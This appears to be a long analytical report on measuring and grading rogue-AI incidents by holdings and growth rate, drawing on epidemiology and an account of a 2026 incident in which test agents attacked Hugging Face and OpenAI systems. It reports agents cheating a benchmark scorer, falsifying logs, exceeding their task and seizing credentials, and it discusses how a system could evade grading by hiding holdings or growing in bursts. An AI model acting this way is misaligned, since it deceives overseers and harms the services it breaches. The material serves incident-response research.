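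The assumption about earnings is demanding. If every copy rented one A100, 100,000 copies would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day, and a million would cost $9 billion to $18 billion a year. To expand, they would have to earn more than that. Copies on hijacked machines would have no rental costs, and one chip can serve several copies at once, so the actual cost could be much lower. Even then, the copies would have to earn far more than an agent that started with $5,000 and made no profit.

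The population also grows from sources other than reinvestment. The share of cyberwarfare agents rises from 20% to 25% by early 2027. If that share holds until April, these agents account for about 230,000 of the 900,000 AIs added since November. States can pay for them whether or not they earn anything. Private owners also add to the total by releasing new AIs. The 45-day figure is therefore the growth rate of a whole population with many sponsors, and a grader could not use it as the expected growth rate of one escaped system.

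Many of these AIs would not count as unsanctioned under the definition used here. They count as rogue in the scenario because nobody can control them anymore, but a military agent that attacks the targets its government chose is doing what its operator authorized.

The forecast has held up better on what AIs can do than on how many are doing it. It predicted an AI that could replicate on its own in early 2026 and an open release about six months later. Palisade showed in May that open-weight models could already do it, at least against easy targets. But O'Reilly said at the time that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this with a locally run language model outside a laboratory. There is no census to show whether the count had reached 100,000 by November. The best-documented incidents of the year involved agents inside AI companies that went too far on an assigned task, not a large population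 of AIs paying for their own servers.

In a reply below the post, the author appears to expect the population to reach a few million at most. By April 2027, most of the rogue AIs in the scenario are running a stolen model called Agent-2, which is about as capable as a human at many tasks but needs a lot of computing power. If the limit were 3 million, a population of 1 million that kept doubling every 45 days would reach it in about ten weeks, so growth would have to slow before then.

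### The share of the world's computing power

The limit would depend on how many chips AI systems could get. In a forum discussion about autonomous replication, one commenter argued that such systems would always have far fewer chips than the leading AI companies and would therefore fall behind. It might be hard to stop them from stealing money, but it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. A larger population of them would also be easier to detect. And if governments could cooperate well enough to slow AI development as a whole, they could presumably restrict rogue AIs too.

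Others in the discussion doubted that governments could cut off the supply. People and companies around the world own large numbers of gaming and data-centre chips, and AIs with money could pay people to buy or rent them. One commenter had rented three machines with eight H100s each the week before without an identity check. If the AIs split into many independent groups, police might find them as hard to eliminate as hacker networks or insurgencies.

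The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The commenter who made the most detailed case for rogue AIs' survival still thought the world could keep most GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, from them, and did not claim they could get even 5%. This commenter also expected the AIs' position to worsen as manufacturers and sellers handled newer chips more carefully. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether a determined effort could eliminate the last few thousand copies.

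The size of the model matters as much as the supply of chips. One participant estimated that a frontier model might take up 5 terabytes and need 8 to 12 machines with eight H100s each. At the rental prices in the Palisade paper, those 64 to 96 chips would cost roughly $4,000 to $9,000 a day, against $24 to $48 for the small Qwen model. This setup could do many tasks at once, so it isn't equivalent to a single small copy, but it would be a much larger initial expense and much harder to hide. Better small models would partly remove that obstacle. Guan and colleagues note that the kinds of chips their worm used have shipped in the millions.

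## Measuring growth during an incident

The world's supply of chips limits how large an AI population could become, but a response team needs to know how fast one particular system is growing now. To find out, the team has to count what the system holds at least twice. If holdings are H₁ at the first count and H₂ at a second count *t* days later, the growth rate is

r = ln(H₂ / H₁) / t

A system that goes from 40 copies to 60 in two days has a growth rate of about 0.2 per day and a doubling time of 3.4 days. The worked examples below, like those for Systems A and B, are illustrative.

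With more than two counts, the team can plot them on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line with slope r. Pellis and colleagues estimated COVID-19 growth this way and found that the estimate depended heavily on which days they included, especially when case numbers were small. For nearly every country, they therefore used the nine days after it had recorded 20 cases. Incident responders would also benefit from fixing such a rule beforehand, because it would stop a grader from picking the days that give a convenient grade.

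### Small counts

Suppose a team finds 5 copies on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. The formula gives a doubling time of one day, but two numbers this small could easily differ by chance. Treating the counts as independent Poisson variables is a common way to allow for this. Each count then varies around its average by roughly the square root of that average. The standard error of ln(H₂ / H₁) is about √(1/H₁ + 1/H₂), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

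| Copies on two successive days | Fast end of the interval | Slow end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5, then 10 | Doubles in 0.39 days | Halves in 1.8 days |
| 50, then 100 | Doubles in 0.67 days | Doubles in 1.96 days |
| 500, then 1,000 | Doubles in 0.87 days | Doubles in 1.18 days |

The first row is compatible with no growth. If the average had stayed the same, the second of two counts totaling 15 would still be 10 or more about 15% of the time.

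Growth is easier to distinguish from chance when the counts are further apart, and dangerous systems need the shortest wait because they grow fastest. If a system has 100 copies and doubles every 21 days, a team with only two counts would have to take them about eight days apart to detect the growth. If the system doubles every three days, little more than one day is enough.

The Poisson assumption suits a sample of a larger population. If the team found every copy on both days, the number did double, and only the underlying growth rate is uncertain. Five new copies are weak evidence of that rate, since without removals they would be compatible with doubling times from about 10 hours to 3 days. The intervals are also too narrow if copies appear in batches, for instance because one script starts five at once.

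A wide interval can still be useful. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* argues that early analyses based on simple models are usually highly valuable, despite their biases. If the critical level is 2,000 copies and a system with 10 copies doubles daily, responders have 7.6 days to intervene. At the fast end of the first row, they have only 3 days. A cautious team would plan for the shorter window and count again the next morning.

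### Populations that die out by chance

A system with only a few copies may also disappear before it gets going, even if it grows on average. Suppose each copy makes new copies at rate *b* and defenders remove it at rate *d*, with *b* greater than *d*. Let *q* be the probability that a population starting from one copy eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to that copy is removal, with probability d/(b + d), or copying, with probability b/(b + d). After copying there are two copies, and both lines must die out, which has probability q². So

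q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

The solution that applies when *b* exceeds *d* is q = d/b. For *n* independent copies, every line must die out, and the probability is

(d/b)ⁿ

Both results are well known in biology. *Stochastic Epidemics in Growing Populations* applies the first to an outbreak that starts with one infected person, and *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* applies the second to a group of dividing cells.

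If d/b is 0.6, a population dies out 60% of the time when it starts from one copy, 22% of the time from three and 0.6% of the time from ten. The expected growth rate is the same in all three cases, so they would get the same grade if graded on growth alone.

Defenders have a better chance of eliminating a system while it is small. If they raise the ratio of the copies' death rate to their birth rate (d/b) from 0.6 to 0.9, the population still grows on average, but ten copies now have a 35% chance of dying out, while a hundred have almost none. But these figures assume that copies survive or fail independently. Copies that run on one stolen account could all vanish when its owner changes the password, and a forgotten copy on a disk might restart a population that seemed to have died out.

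Chance extinction also distorts the growth rates that investigators measure, because they mostly see the systems that survived. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues, 2021) shows that outbreaks which escape extinction typically had a lucky start and grew faster at first than they would later. For example, if systems start with one copy, have a d/b of 0.6 and double every three days in the long run, they average 2 copies after three days, counting those that died out. Those that never die out average 4.25 copies, for an apparent doubling time of 1.4 days. The bias fades quickly, and over the next three days the survivors' average rises to 9.6, for a doubling time of 2.5 days.

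*Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks* simulated epidemics in six Italian provinces and found that estimates of transmission from small outbreaks were noisy and tended to be too high, then became more accurate as the outbreaks grew. A very high growth rate in the first days of an AI incident is therefore a reason to measure it again soon, but a weak basis for forecasting the following month.

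### Incomplete and widening searches

Investigators rarely find everything a system holds. That makes the measured stock too low, but the measured growth rate is still correct as long as they keep detecting the same share. When the share changes, the error goes straight into the rate:

measured growth rate = true growth rate + growth rate of the detected share

Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) used simulated epidemics to test how changes in testing affect estimates based on the growth in confirmed cases, in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*. The estimates were unbiased when health workers tested a constant 10% of true cases, too high when that share rose steadily, and too low when it fell.

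A rising share is the more likely problem for an incident team, because a search usually widens after the first discovery. If the number of hijacked servers stays at 100 while the team's search covers 10% of them on the first day, then 20%, 40% and 80% on the next three, the team will find 10, 20, 40 and 80 servers. The system will seem to double every day. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a search that starts at 10% can produce at most a tenfold false rise, or 3.3 doublings, but the team will seldom know its starting coverage.

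The July 2026 incident had examples of this. At the end of the month, OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into four services besides Hugging Face (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). The number of known victims rose from one to five, although all the break-ins had taken place during the original incident. Similarly, METR began with about 285 agent transcripts, and a broader search later produced an overlapping set of 1,196, which brought the total to about 1,300.

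Pitzer and colleagues recommend tracking the number of tests and the share that come back positive. Incident responders could likewise record how many machines they search. If they checked 1,000 machines at random and found 10 copies, then checked 2,000 and found 20, the share would be 1% both times, with no sign of growth. Real searches start where copies are most likely to be, so the share tends to fall as the search widens. Checking the same randomly chosen machines every day would avoid that problem, though the sample would have to be large to catch a system with few copies.

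The team can also check the ages of the copies it finds. Czuppon and colleagues note that during exponential growth, the ages of all infections so far follow a distribution that depends only on the growth rate. With a doubling time of three days, half of all the copies ever made are less than three days old. If most newly discovered copies date from weeks ago, the search has probably widened. The team must include copies that defenders have already removed, because the remaining ones tend to be younger. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* similarly estimates an epidemic's course from the amount of virus in people tested at random over one to three days.

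Counting copies by the date they started also helps with reporting delays. Pitzer and colleagues found that a change in the reporting delay was the hardest bias to spot, because the share of positive tests stayed roughly constant. If a cloud provider sends a week's logs in one batch, counting by start date avoids the sudden jump that would appear in a count by arrival date.

### Public-health methods for AI incidents

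Researchers who track AI incidents worldwide face similar distortions. The count may rise because people report more incidents, because they use AI more or because each use has become more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from epidemiology, which is to estimate harm and exposure separately over two periods and compare the trends.

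Their main example is conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which they estimate rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Responses that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harmful responses therefore increased by about 70%, while the rate per conversation nearly halved. The framework classes this trend as "Mitigating", but with a probability of only 59%, because the estimates extend OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. When experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, the framework does not classify the trend.

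A grader should not divide one system's holdings by the amount of AI in use, since a thousand hijacked servers are no less of a problem when more people use chatbots. The preference for trends still applies. Mengesha and colleagues find trends more robust than totals because stable biases cancel out if the measurement method stays fixed.

Correcting for changes in reporting can substantially alter an estimate of how fast incidents are growing. In *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) counted 65 scheming incidents in the first month and 319 in the last. Meanwhile, posts that appeared to report scheming, whether credible or not, increased 1.7-fold. The midpoints of the two months are about 120 days apart, so the raw count doubled every 52 days. Subtracting the growth rate of the posts, on the assumption that they increased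 only because people became more likely to report, lengthens the doubling time to about 79 days. This correction is too large if people posted more partly because AI systems schemed more. It could also be too small, because users may have become better at documenting what they saw, as the paper acknowledges.

News reports are a worse source. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a database of media-reported incidents involving self-driving cars with the collisions that companies must report to California. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month and the state recorded 0 to 22. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and shifting them by up to six months to allow for reporting delays didn't produce a significant match. When the researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, such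 as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide which phase a type of incident is in, with statistics as one input. Their support for this is fairly thin, because they read the self-driving reports and identified the main changes in deployment themselves, but did not test the judgement of an expert panel. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to estimate growth from press coverage, where the share of incidents that gets reported can change from month to month.

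### Systems that keep their grade low

Public-health methods work less well when someone causes harm on purpose. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't declare their activity and failed attacks go unreported. An AI system that knew how responders graded incidents might even adjust its behaviour to get a lower grade.

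A system could keep its grade low by growing slowly. To stay at Level 1 on the growth scale, it would have to take more than 100 days to double. Starting from System B's $10,000, it would then need over four and a half years to reach $1 billion. This would give defenders most of the extra time that an early alarm is supposed to provide, but they would waste it if the low grade led them to ignore the system. A system already near the critical level would also lose little by slowing down.

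Growth in bursts is harder to measure. Suppose a system expands eightfold in one day, then stops growing for the rest of an eight-week period. Weekly measurements would show no growth in seven of the eight weeks, but the average doubling time over the whole period would be under 19 days, which is Level 3. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method, which compares one period with the next and so misses a spike that reverses in between. Graders can reduce the problem by calculating growth over several windows, such as a day, a week and two months.

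A system could also hide a growing share of its holdings. If its copies increase by 20% a day while the detected share falls at the same rate, the number of detected copies hardly changes. Some evidence suggests that agents would interfere with the records a grader relies on. METR found that agents in the July incident had worked out how to make their logs show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them in small-scale tests. The agents were trying to deceive a benchmark's automated scorer, but incident graders would use the same kind of logs.

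Graders can make growth harder to hide by tracking several indicators together. A system that keeps its number of copies flat may still have to pay for computing power, use new credentials or move more data, and suppressing all of these would interfere with whatever it was trying to do. But extra indicators also bring extra false alarms. If each of five independent indicators gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks, at least one will do so in 23% of weeks. Requiring two at once, much like the Institute for Security and Technology's Level 3, reduces that to about 2%, but misses any system that triggers only one indicator.

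### Who holds the data

Tracking several indicators means getting data from several organizations, since no single one is likely to see everything a system holds.

| Data holder | Measures of holdings | Measures of growth | Likely blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Machines and chips in use | Dates when machines started and stopped | Copies at other providers, rentals that look ordinary |
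| Payment firms | Account balances | Dated payments in and out | Money held elsewhere, hijacked computing power |
| AI developers | Running agents, the access they have | Number of active agents over time | Open-weight models on other people's machines |
| Victims | Accounts, machines and data the system reached | Dated access logs | Other victims |

Payment firms could give the most exact figure for money held, and cloud providers probably the best growth rate for rented copies, because they bill by the hour. For an agent still inside an AI company, the developer's records matter most. Victims may be the first to notice anything, but their logs mainly show how active the agents were, not how much they controlled. For example, Hugging Face's timeline listed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went*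 (2026).

In that incident, the developer and the victim each had part of the evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI's transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which are needed to calculate a growth rate. METR had to estimate the times and check its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

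Investigators can also combine records to estimate what they have missed. If a cloud provider finds 40 hijacked machines, a victim finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the provider has found 40% of the victim's machines. If the provider also found 40% of all the hijacked machines, there are about 100 in total. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous machines. METR did a simpler check of this kind, tracing 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them to see how complete its transcripts were.

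This only helps if the data are timely and detailed enough, and data in public databases are usually neither. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives each campaign a single record, however many pieces it involves, so its entries can't show growth within an incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that reports can take weeks or months to appear in such databases. They add that even the EU AI Act allows 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident. System B would grow 32-fold in 15 days.

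## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, graded both ways

The attack on Hugging Face ended after about five days, long before a 15-day report would have been due. On 26 August, OpenAI published an investigation of the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, jointly published another. The two reports contain enough dated figures to grade the incident by holdings and by growth rate. The levels and doubling times below are illustrative calculations from those figures, not grades that OpenAI or METR assigned.

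### From one message to about 1,200 agents

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and intended each agent to work alone on its own task. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some began leaving each other notes in a shared store of software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

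Agents had been using a store of this kind as a message board since May. By 4 July they were making so many requests that the store crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem, but agents recreated the board two days later by a different method. The table combines exact times from OpenAI's technical report with approximate times and agent counts from METR.

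| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face user credentials |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server, with about 700 agents in the attack by that afternoon |
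| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest, and the total number of participants reaches about 1,200 |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the classifications in detail. It found 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 66 had a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, so most were seeking resources to some extent.

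### What the agents held

In total, 1,200 agents took part, which would be Level 4 on a scale where Level 1 starts at one agent and each later level starts at ten times as many. But METR counts 533 agents as active on the board around the start of the attack, which would be Level 3. A cumulative total also can't fall, so a grade based on it would have stayed at Level 4 after many of the agents stopped running on 12 July.

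The agents may not count as holdings, since OpenAI had started every one of them. They worked as a group to some extent. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and some agents ran experiments for the others even though this meant giving up their own chance of passing the test. But agents also ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. The number of agents is probably best treated as a measure of the labour available to the group.

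The agents' access is easier to measure. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and administrator-level access to a cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI doesn't list money or model weights among the things they obtained, so a scale that counted only money would give the incident no level. At the invented prices used earlier, renting 41 servers for a month would cost $41,000, or Level 1 on the dollar scale, and buying them would cost $1.23 million, or Level 3. The servers were useful to the agents largely because of the credentials stored on them, which neither price reflects.

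Nobody outside OpenAI can grade the incident by computing power, because the company redacted the agents' budgets from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. Even the unredacted budgets would need careful interpretation, since the agents pooled computing power from separate test runs. For a rough sense of scale, METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of free credits, mostly to have AI agents analyse the records.

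On 13 July, the agents also stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for OpenAI's package store. Hugging Face locked them out of its own systems that day, but the key remained in OpenAI's store. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found it and regained administrator access. Agents also took control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines that day and read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys. A grader who counted only the agents still active on 13 July would have missed the key, which was the resource that mattered most on 19 July.

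### How fast participation grew

Going from about 50 participants to 1,200 in about five days takes 4.6 doublings, or one every 1.1 days. That rate would be Level 4 on the growth scale and nearly three times System B's. The pace was already slowing, but if it had held, a million agents would have taken part by about 24 July.

| Period | Participants | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 hours | 1 to 53 | 31 minutes |
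| Next 3 hours | 53 to 76 | 5.8 hours |
| From then to the end of 13 July | 76 to about 1,200 | 1.2 days |

The first doubling time also depends on the starting point. OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before the first message in METR's account. Measuring from that entry would lengthen the doubling time to 1.7 hours.

The more basic problem with the forecast of a million agents is that the agents were not creating more agents. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of them on 7 July and added more batches on 10 and 11 July. Participation grew as more of them found the board. In terms of the reinvestment model, the agents earned nothing and bought no copies, so they had no growth of their own. The number on the board could not exceed the number OpenAI chose to run, and OpenAI could have stopped the growth by ending the tests.

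The growth rate measured how readily agents joined in. After one agent obtained internal data from Hugging Face, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within a day. That would be useful to someone deciding whether to launch another batch, because most new agents that found the board would probably join. But a share can't exceed 100%, so from 20% it can double only 2.3 times.

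The growth in access was closer to reinvestment. Agents ran a command on their first Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July and had reached 41 servers by the end of 13 July at the latest, so the average doubling time was no more than about 10 hours. Credentials from the first servers helped them reach other systems, so earlier gains produced later ones. However, OpenAI gives no dated counts between the first server and the 41st, and the total may have risen in a few jumps. For example, an agent used a single stolen credential to list about 54 further destinations. Hugging Face also had a limited number of servers to take.

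The agents' daily activity gives yet another answer. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 1,135 actions on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Activity therefore doubled about every 9 hours from the first day to the second, then halved about every 17 hours. All 11 of the agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face locked the others out, so the defenders did not cause most of that fall. METR thinks something outside the 11 agents' control ended their runs, but could not find out what.

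### Estimates of size in July and August

Neither of the first public accounts gave the number of agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an "autonomous AI agent system" and more than 17,000 recorded events. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of its models. The public apparently thought one or two agents were involved, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts that figure with METR's count.

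One or two agents would be Level 1, the 700 attackers Level 3, and all 1,200 participants Level 4. Relying on the early impression of one or two agents would have put the incident two or three levels too low. The attack on Hugging Face was already over by then, and only the estimate changed afterwards. A grader who treated two agents on 21 July and 700 on 26 August as successive readings would have wrongly concluded that the attack was doubling about every four days.

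Descriptions of the harm changed less. In July, Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's August report added important details, such as the four code repositories. But the new count of agents did not mean Hugging Face had lost hundreds of times as much data.

Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that revising an account does not show that the reporting failed, but that changing its claims silently would be a failure. The same rule would suit incident grades. If each grade carried both its publication date and the date of the evidence behind it, people could tell whether a grade rose because the incident had grown or because the estimate of it had been revised upward.

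### Detection and response

OpenAI took ten and a half days to detect the incident, measured from the first message on the main board. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, so detection accounted for about 98% of the delay before the first countermeasure. But in those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets and created a new administrator account.

Hugging Face reacted faster. Agents first obtained its internal data early on a Saturday, and the company locked them out the following Monday. It has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

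OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside its research network, and responders traced this to agents using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before, but responders apparently did not discover this until they investigated the crash on 5 July.

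A grade based on what responders knew on 27 June would probably have been low by either measure. On 7 July, when testing resumed, it would have been even lower, because OpenAI had wiped the board and revoked the agents' credentials. But the main model behind the attack had been in training while agents were using the earlier board, and OpenAI found that some agents learned during training to communicate this way. Neither measure would have shown that the model was likely to communicate this way again.

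OpenAI states that its current monitoring, which checks the reasoning agents write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. The alert would have come by early on 10 July, at least nine days before the real one. This claim is hard to check because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, and METR did not assess OpenAI's account.

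An earlier alert would also have been useless if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If that rule had been in force and the alert had come on time, staff would probably have stopped the agents before the breach.

### Competing judgements of seriousness

In July, OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving state-of-the-art abilities, and in August it also called the event a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Platformer reports that the investigation changed Cotra's understanding of the attack by showing that it had involved more agents and message boards than previously known, and that some agents had volunteered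 to end their runs early to help others.

The number of agents measures resources held, but the other findings concern how agents behave. A warning shot is serious because of what it suggests about later incidents, so it can be very important even if the agents gained little and soon lost it. Judging incidents this way is reasonable when deciding how much to invest in prevention. It would be less useful to a duty officer choosing between two ongoing incidents.

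SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques mundane and only the autonomy new. It advises readers to treat the framing as marketing until someone independent corroborates it. METR's investigation corroborates the autonomy, but it did not cover the extent of the security breach.

The dispute over the word "rogue" is about motive. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) uses it, despite objections experts had raised in Scientific American. METR found evidence for both sides. The agents seldom seemed interested in deceiving people, but they often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. METR searched the transcripts and found none in which an agent tried to alert a human. The choice of word would affect neither grade, because the number of agents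 and servers is the same either way.

A LessWrong post, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, calls the 19 July breach of OpenAI's own systems "far scarier and more serious" than the attack on Hugging Face, citing the greater ability of the model involved and how easily events could have got out of control. That judgement also uses neither measure, although a grade based on access might be consistent with it, because the agents had gained control of a cluster that supported OpenAI's test environments.

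OpenAI came closest to grading by holdings on 28 July, when it said it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale. It distinguished the breach of Hugging Face's platform from the use of individual accounts on other services. But the triggers it is developing for future incidents are based mainly on behaviour, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents. Such a trigger could apply to the first few notes on a message board, when there is almost nothing to count and no growth rate to measure.

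Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September 2026. It found three of them in past test runs. The earliest of those three went unnoticed for many times longer than OpenAI's ten and a half days, but the intrusion did not grow during that time.

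## Scales that combine holdings and growth

A growth scale gives a low grade to an intrusion that lasts for months without growing, and a holdings scale gives a low grade to a system that doubles every three days while it is still small. A scale that uses both measures could catch both incidents, and there are at least four ways to build one. The table applies them to Systems A and B, assuming a critical level of $1 billion. Like the other calculations for these two systems, it is illustrative.

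| Design | Data needed | Result with a 14-day response delay | Result with a 45-day response delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-axis table | Holdings, doubling time | A: holdings 4, growth 2. B: holdings 1, growth 4 | Same |
| Projected holdings | Holdings, doubling time, response delay | A first, $11.1 million against $254,000 | B first, $328 million against $14.1 million |
| Time left | Holdings, doubling time, critical level | B first, 50 days against 598 | Same |
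| Separate labels | Evidence of harm or potential harm, time left | A more severe, B more urgent | Same |

### A two-axis table

Graders using a two-axis table find a system's level on the holdings scale and on the growth scale, then look up the cell where the two levels meet. The table shows both levels, but a duty officer with one response team still has to know which incident to handle first. The designers could decide this in advance by assigning a priority to each of the 16 cells.

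Adding the two levels gives A 6 points and B 5. On these scales, one more level means either ten times the holdings or about a third of the doubling time, so the sum treats those two changes as equally serious in every incident. However, their relative seriousness depends on the response delay. A system that doubles every 10 days grows 1.9 times as much as one that doubles every 30 days if the response takes 14 days, and 16 times as much if it takes 60.

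Systems in the same cell can also differ greatly. Growth Level 4 covers every doubling time under 10 days. In two weeks, a system that doubles every 9 days roughly triples, while one that doubles daily grows more than 16,000-fold.

### Projected holdings

To grade by projected holdings, graders multiply present holdings by the growth they expect during the response delay, then apply the ordinary dollar scale. With a 14-day delay, A is at Level 4 and B at Level 2. With a 45-day delay, A is still at Level 4, but B reaches Level 5, which would begin at $100 million. Setting the two projections equal gives the delay at which the order changes:

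delay = log₂(A's holdings / B's holdings) / (1/B's doubling time − 1/A's doubling time)

For these systems it is about 31 days. The ranking therefore depends on how quickly responders can act as well as on the systems. A company that can revoke credentials within hours and a government that needs court orders and help from abroad could rank A and B differently and both be right.

So a grade can rise when nothing about the system has changed, for instance because half the response team is on holiday. An agency could also make its incidents look milder by claiming that it responds faster than it does. Graders should therefore publish the delay they assumed. To compare incidents from different years, they could use the same delay, such as 30 days, for all of them.

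The design's main weakness is that a long delay magnifies errors in the growth rate. If B's doubling time is between 2.5 and 4 days, its projected holdings after 14 days are between $113,000 and $485,000. After 45 days, they are between $24 million and $2.6 billion, a range that runs from Level 4 to Level 6. B ranks above A throughout that range, so the order of two incidents can be more reliable than either grade. The forecast also assumes steady growth, which becomes less plausible the longer the delay.

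### Time left

Graders can instead calculate the intervention window and compare it with the response delay. B's window is 50 days, so a 45-day response would leave 5 days to spare and a 60-day response would be too late. Only this design directly tests whether a response will arrive in time, but it is also the only one that requires a critical level, which nobody knows with any confidence.

A grade based only on time left also leaves out what a system can do before it reaches the critical level. A system that holds $900 million and has stopped growing has unlimited time left, so it would get the lowest grade, even though it could do far more damage today than A or B. Designers could prevent this by setting a minimum grade for large holdings.

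### Separate labels

The Common Alerting Protocol labels severity and urgency separately, and an AI incident scale could do the same. Unlike a two-axis table, separate labels don't restrict graders to holdings and growth rate. The defence ministry's logistics agent could get a high severity label because of its access, although it owns no money and isn't growing. Graders would first have to agree on what counts as harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which draws on methods from safety engineering, describes one view in which losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself. In the more common view, it is a dangerous state that may lead to harm.

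Someone compiling a record of harm needs the severity label, while a duty officer mostly needs the urgency label. But the officer still has to choose between a severe incident and an urgent one, so separate labels only postpone the ranking problem. Urgency labels also go out of date quickly. "50 days left" for System B would be wrong by the next morning, so each urgency label would need a date and time.

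### Gruetzemacher's classes and matrices

Gruetzemacher's framework for catastrophic incidents is the most detailed published scheme of this kind. It sorts incidents into three classes by the containment they merit: isolating a single facility (Class 0), shutting down computing clusters or disrupting networks (Class 1), or a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure (Class 2).

A class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would cause. If closing a region's data centres would cost $5 billion, for example, an incident would have to cause about $5 billion in damage to justify closing them. Preparation reduces the damage the measures cause, so the classes depend partly on how well prepared society is, much as projected holdings depend on how fast responders are. Gruetzemacher recommends building up food supplies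 and backup power so that leaders will be more willing to order drastic measures when they need to.

It isn't entirely clear whether the damage must already have happened. The passage on thresholds refers to damage that exceeds a set level, but the discussion of Class 2 weighs the cost of a shutdown against the threat. The difference matters for a fast-growing system, because closing one region's data centres may no longer stop it once it has done $5 billion of damage.

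Gruetzemacher uses two matrices to match incidents with measures. One grades adversarial incidents by the system's strategic capability and by its entrenchment, meaning how deeply it is embedded in critical infrastructure. The other grades accidental incidents by entrenchment and by "speed and coupling", meaning how fast events unfold and how tightly the systems depend on one another.

| | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
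|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, high capability | Self-exfiltration window: a capable system has just escaped and has no backups yet | Rogue AI: a sophisticated system resists control and may own money or physical assets |
| Adversarial, lower capability | Nuisance rogue: a system resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | Swarm: many modest agents copy themselves across clouds and consumer devices |
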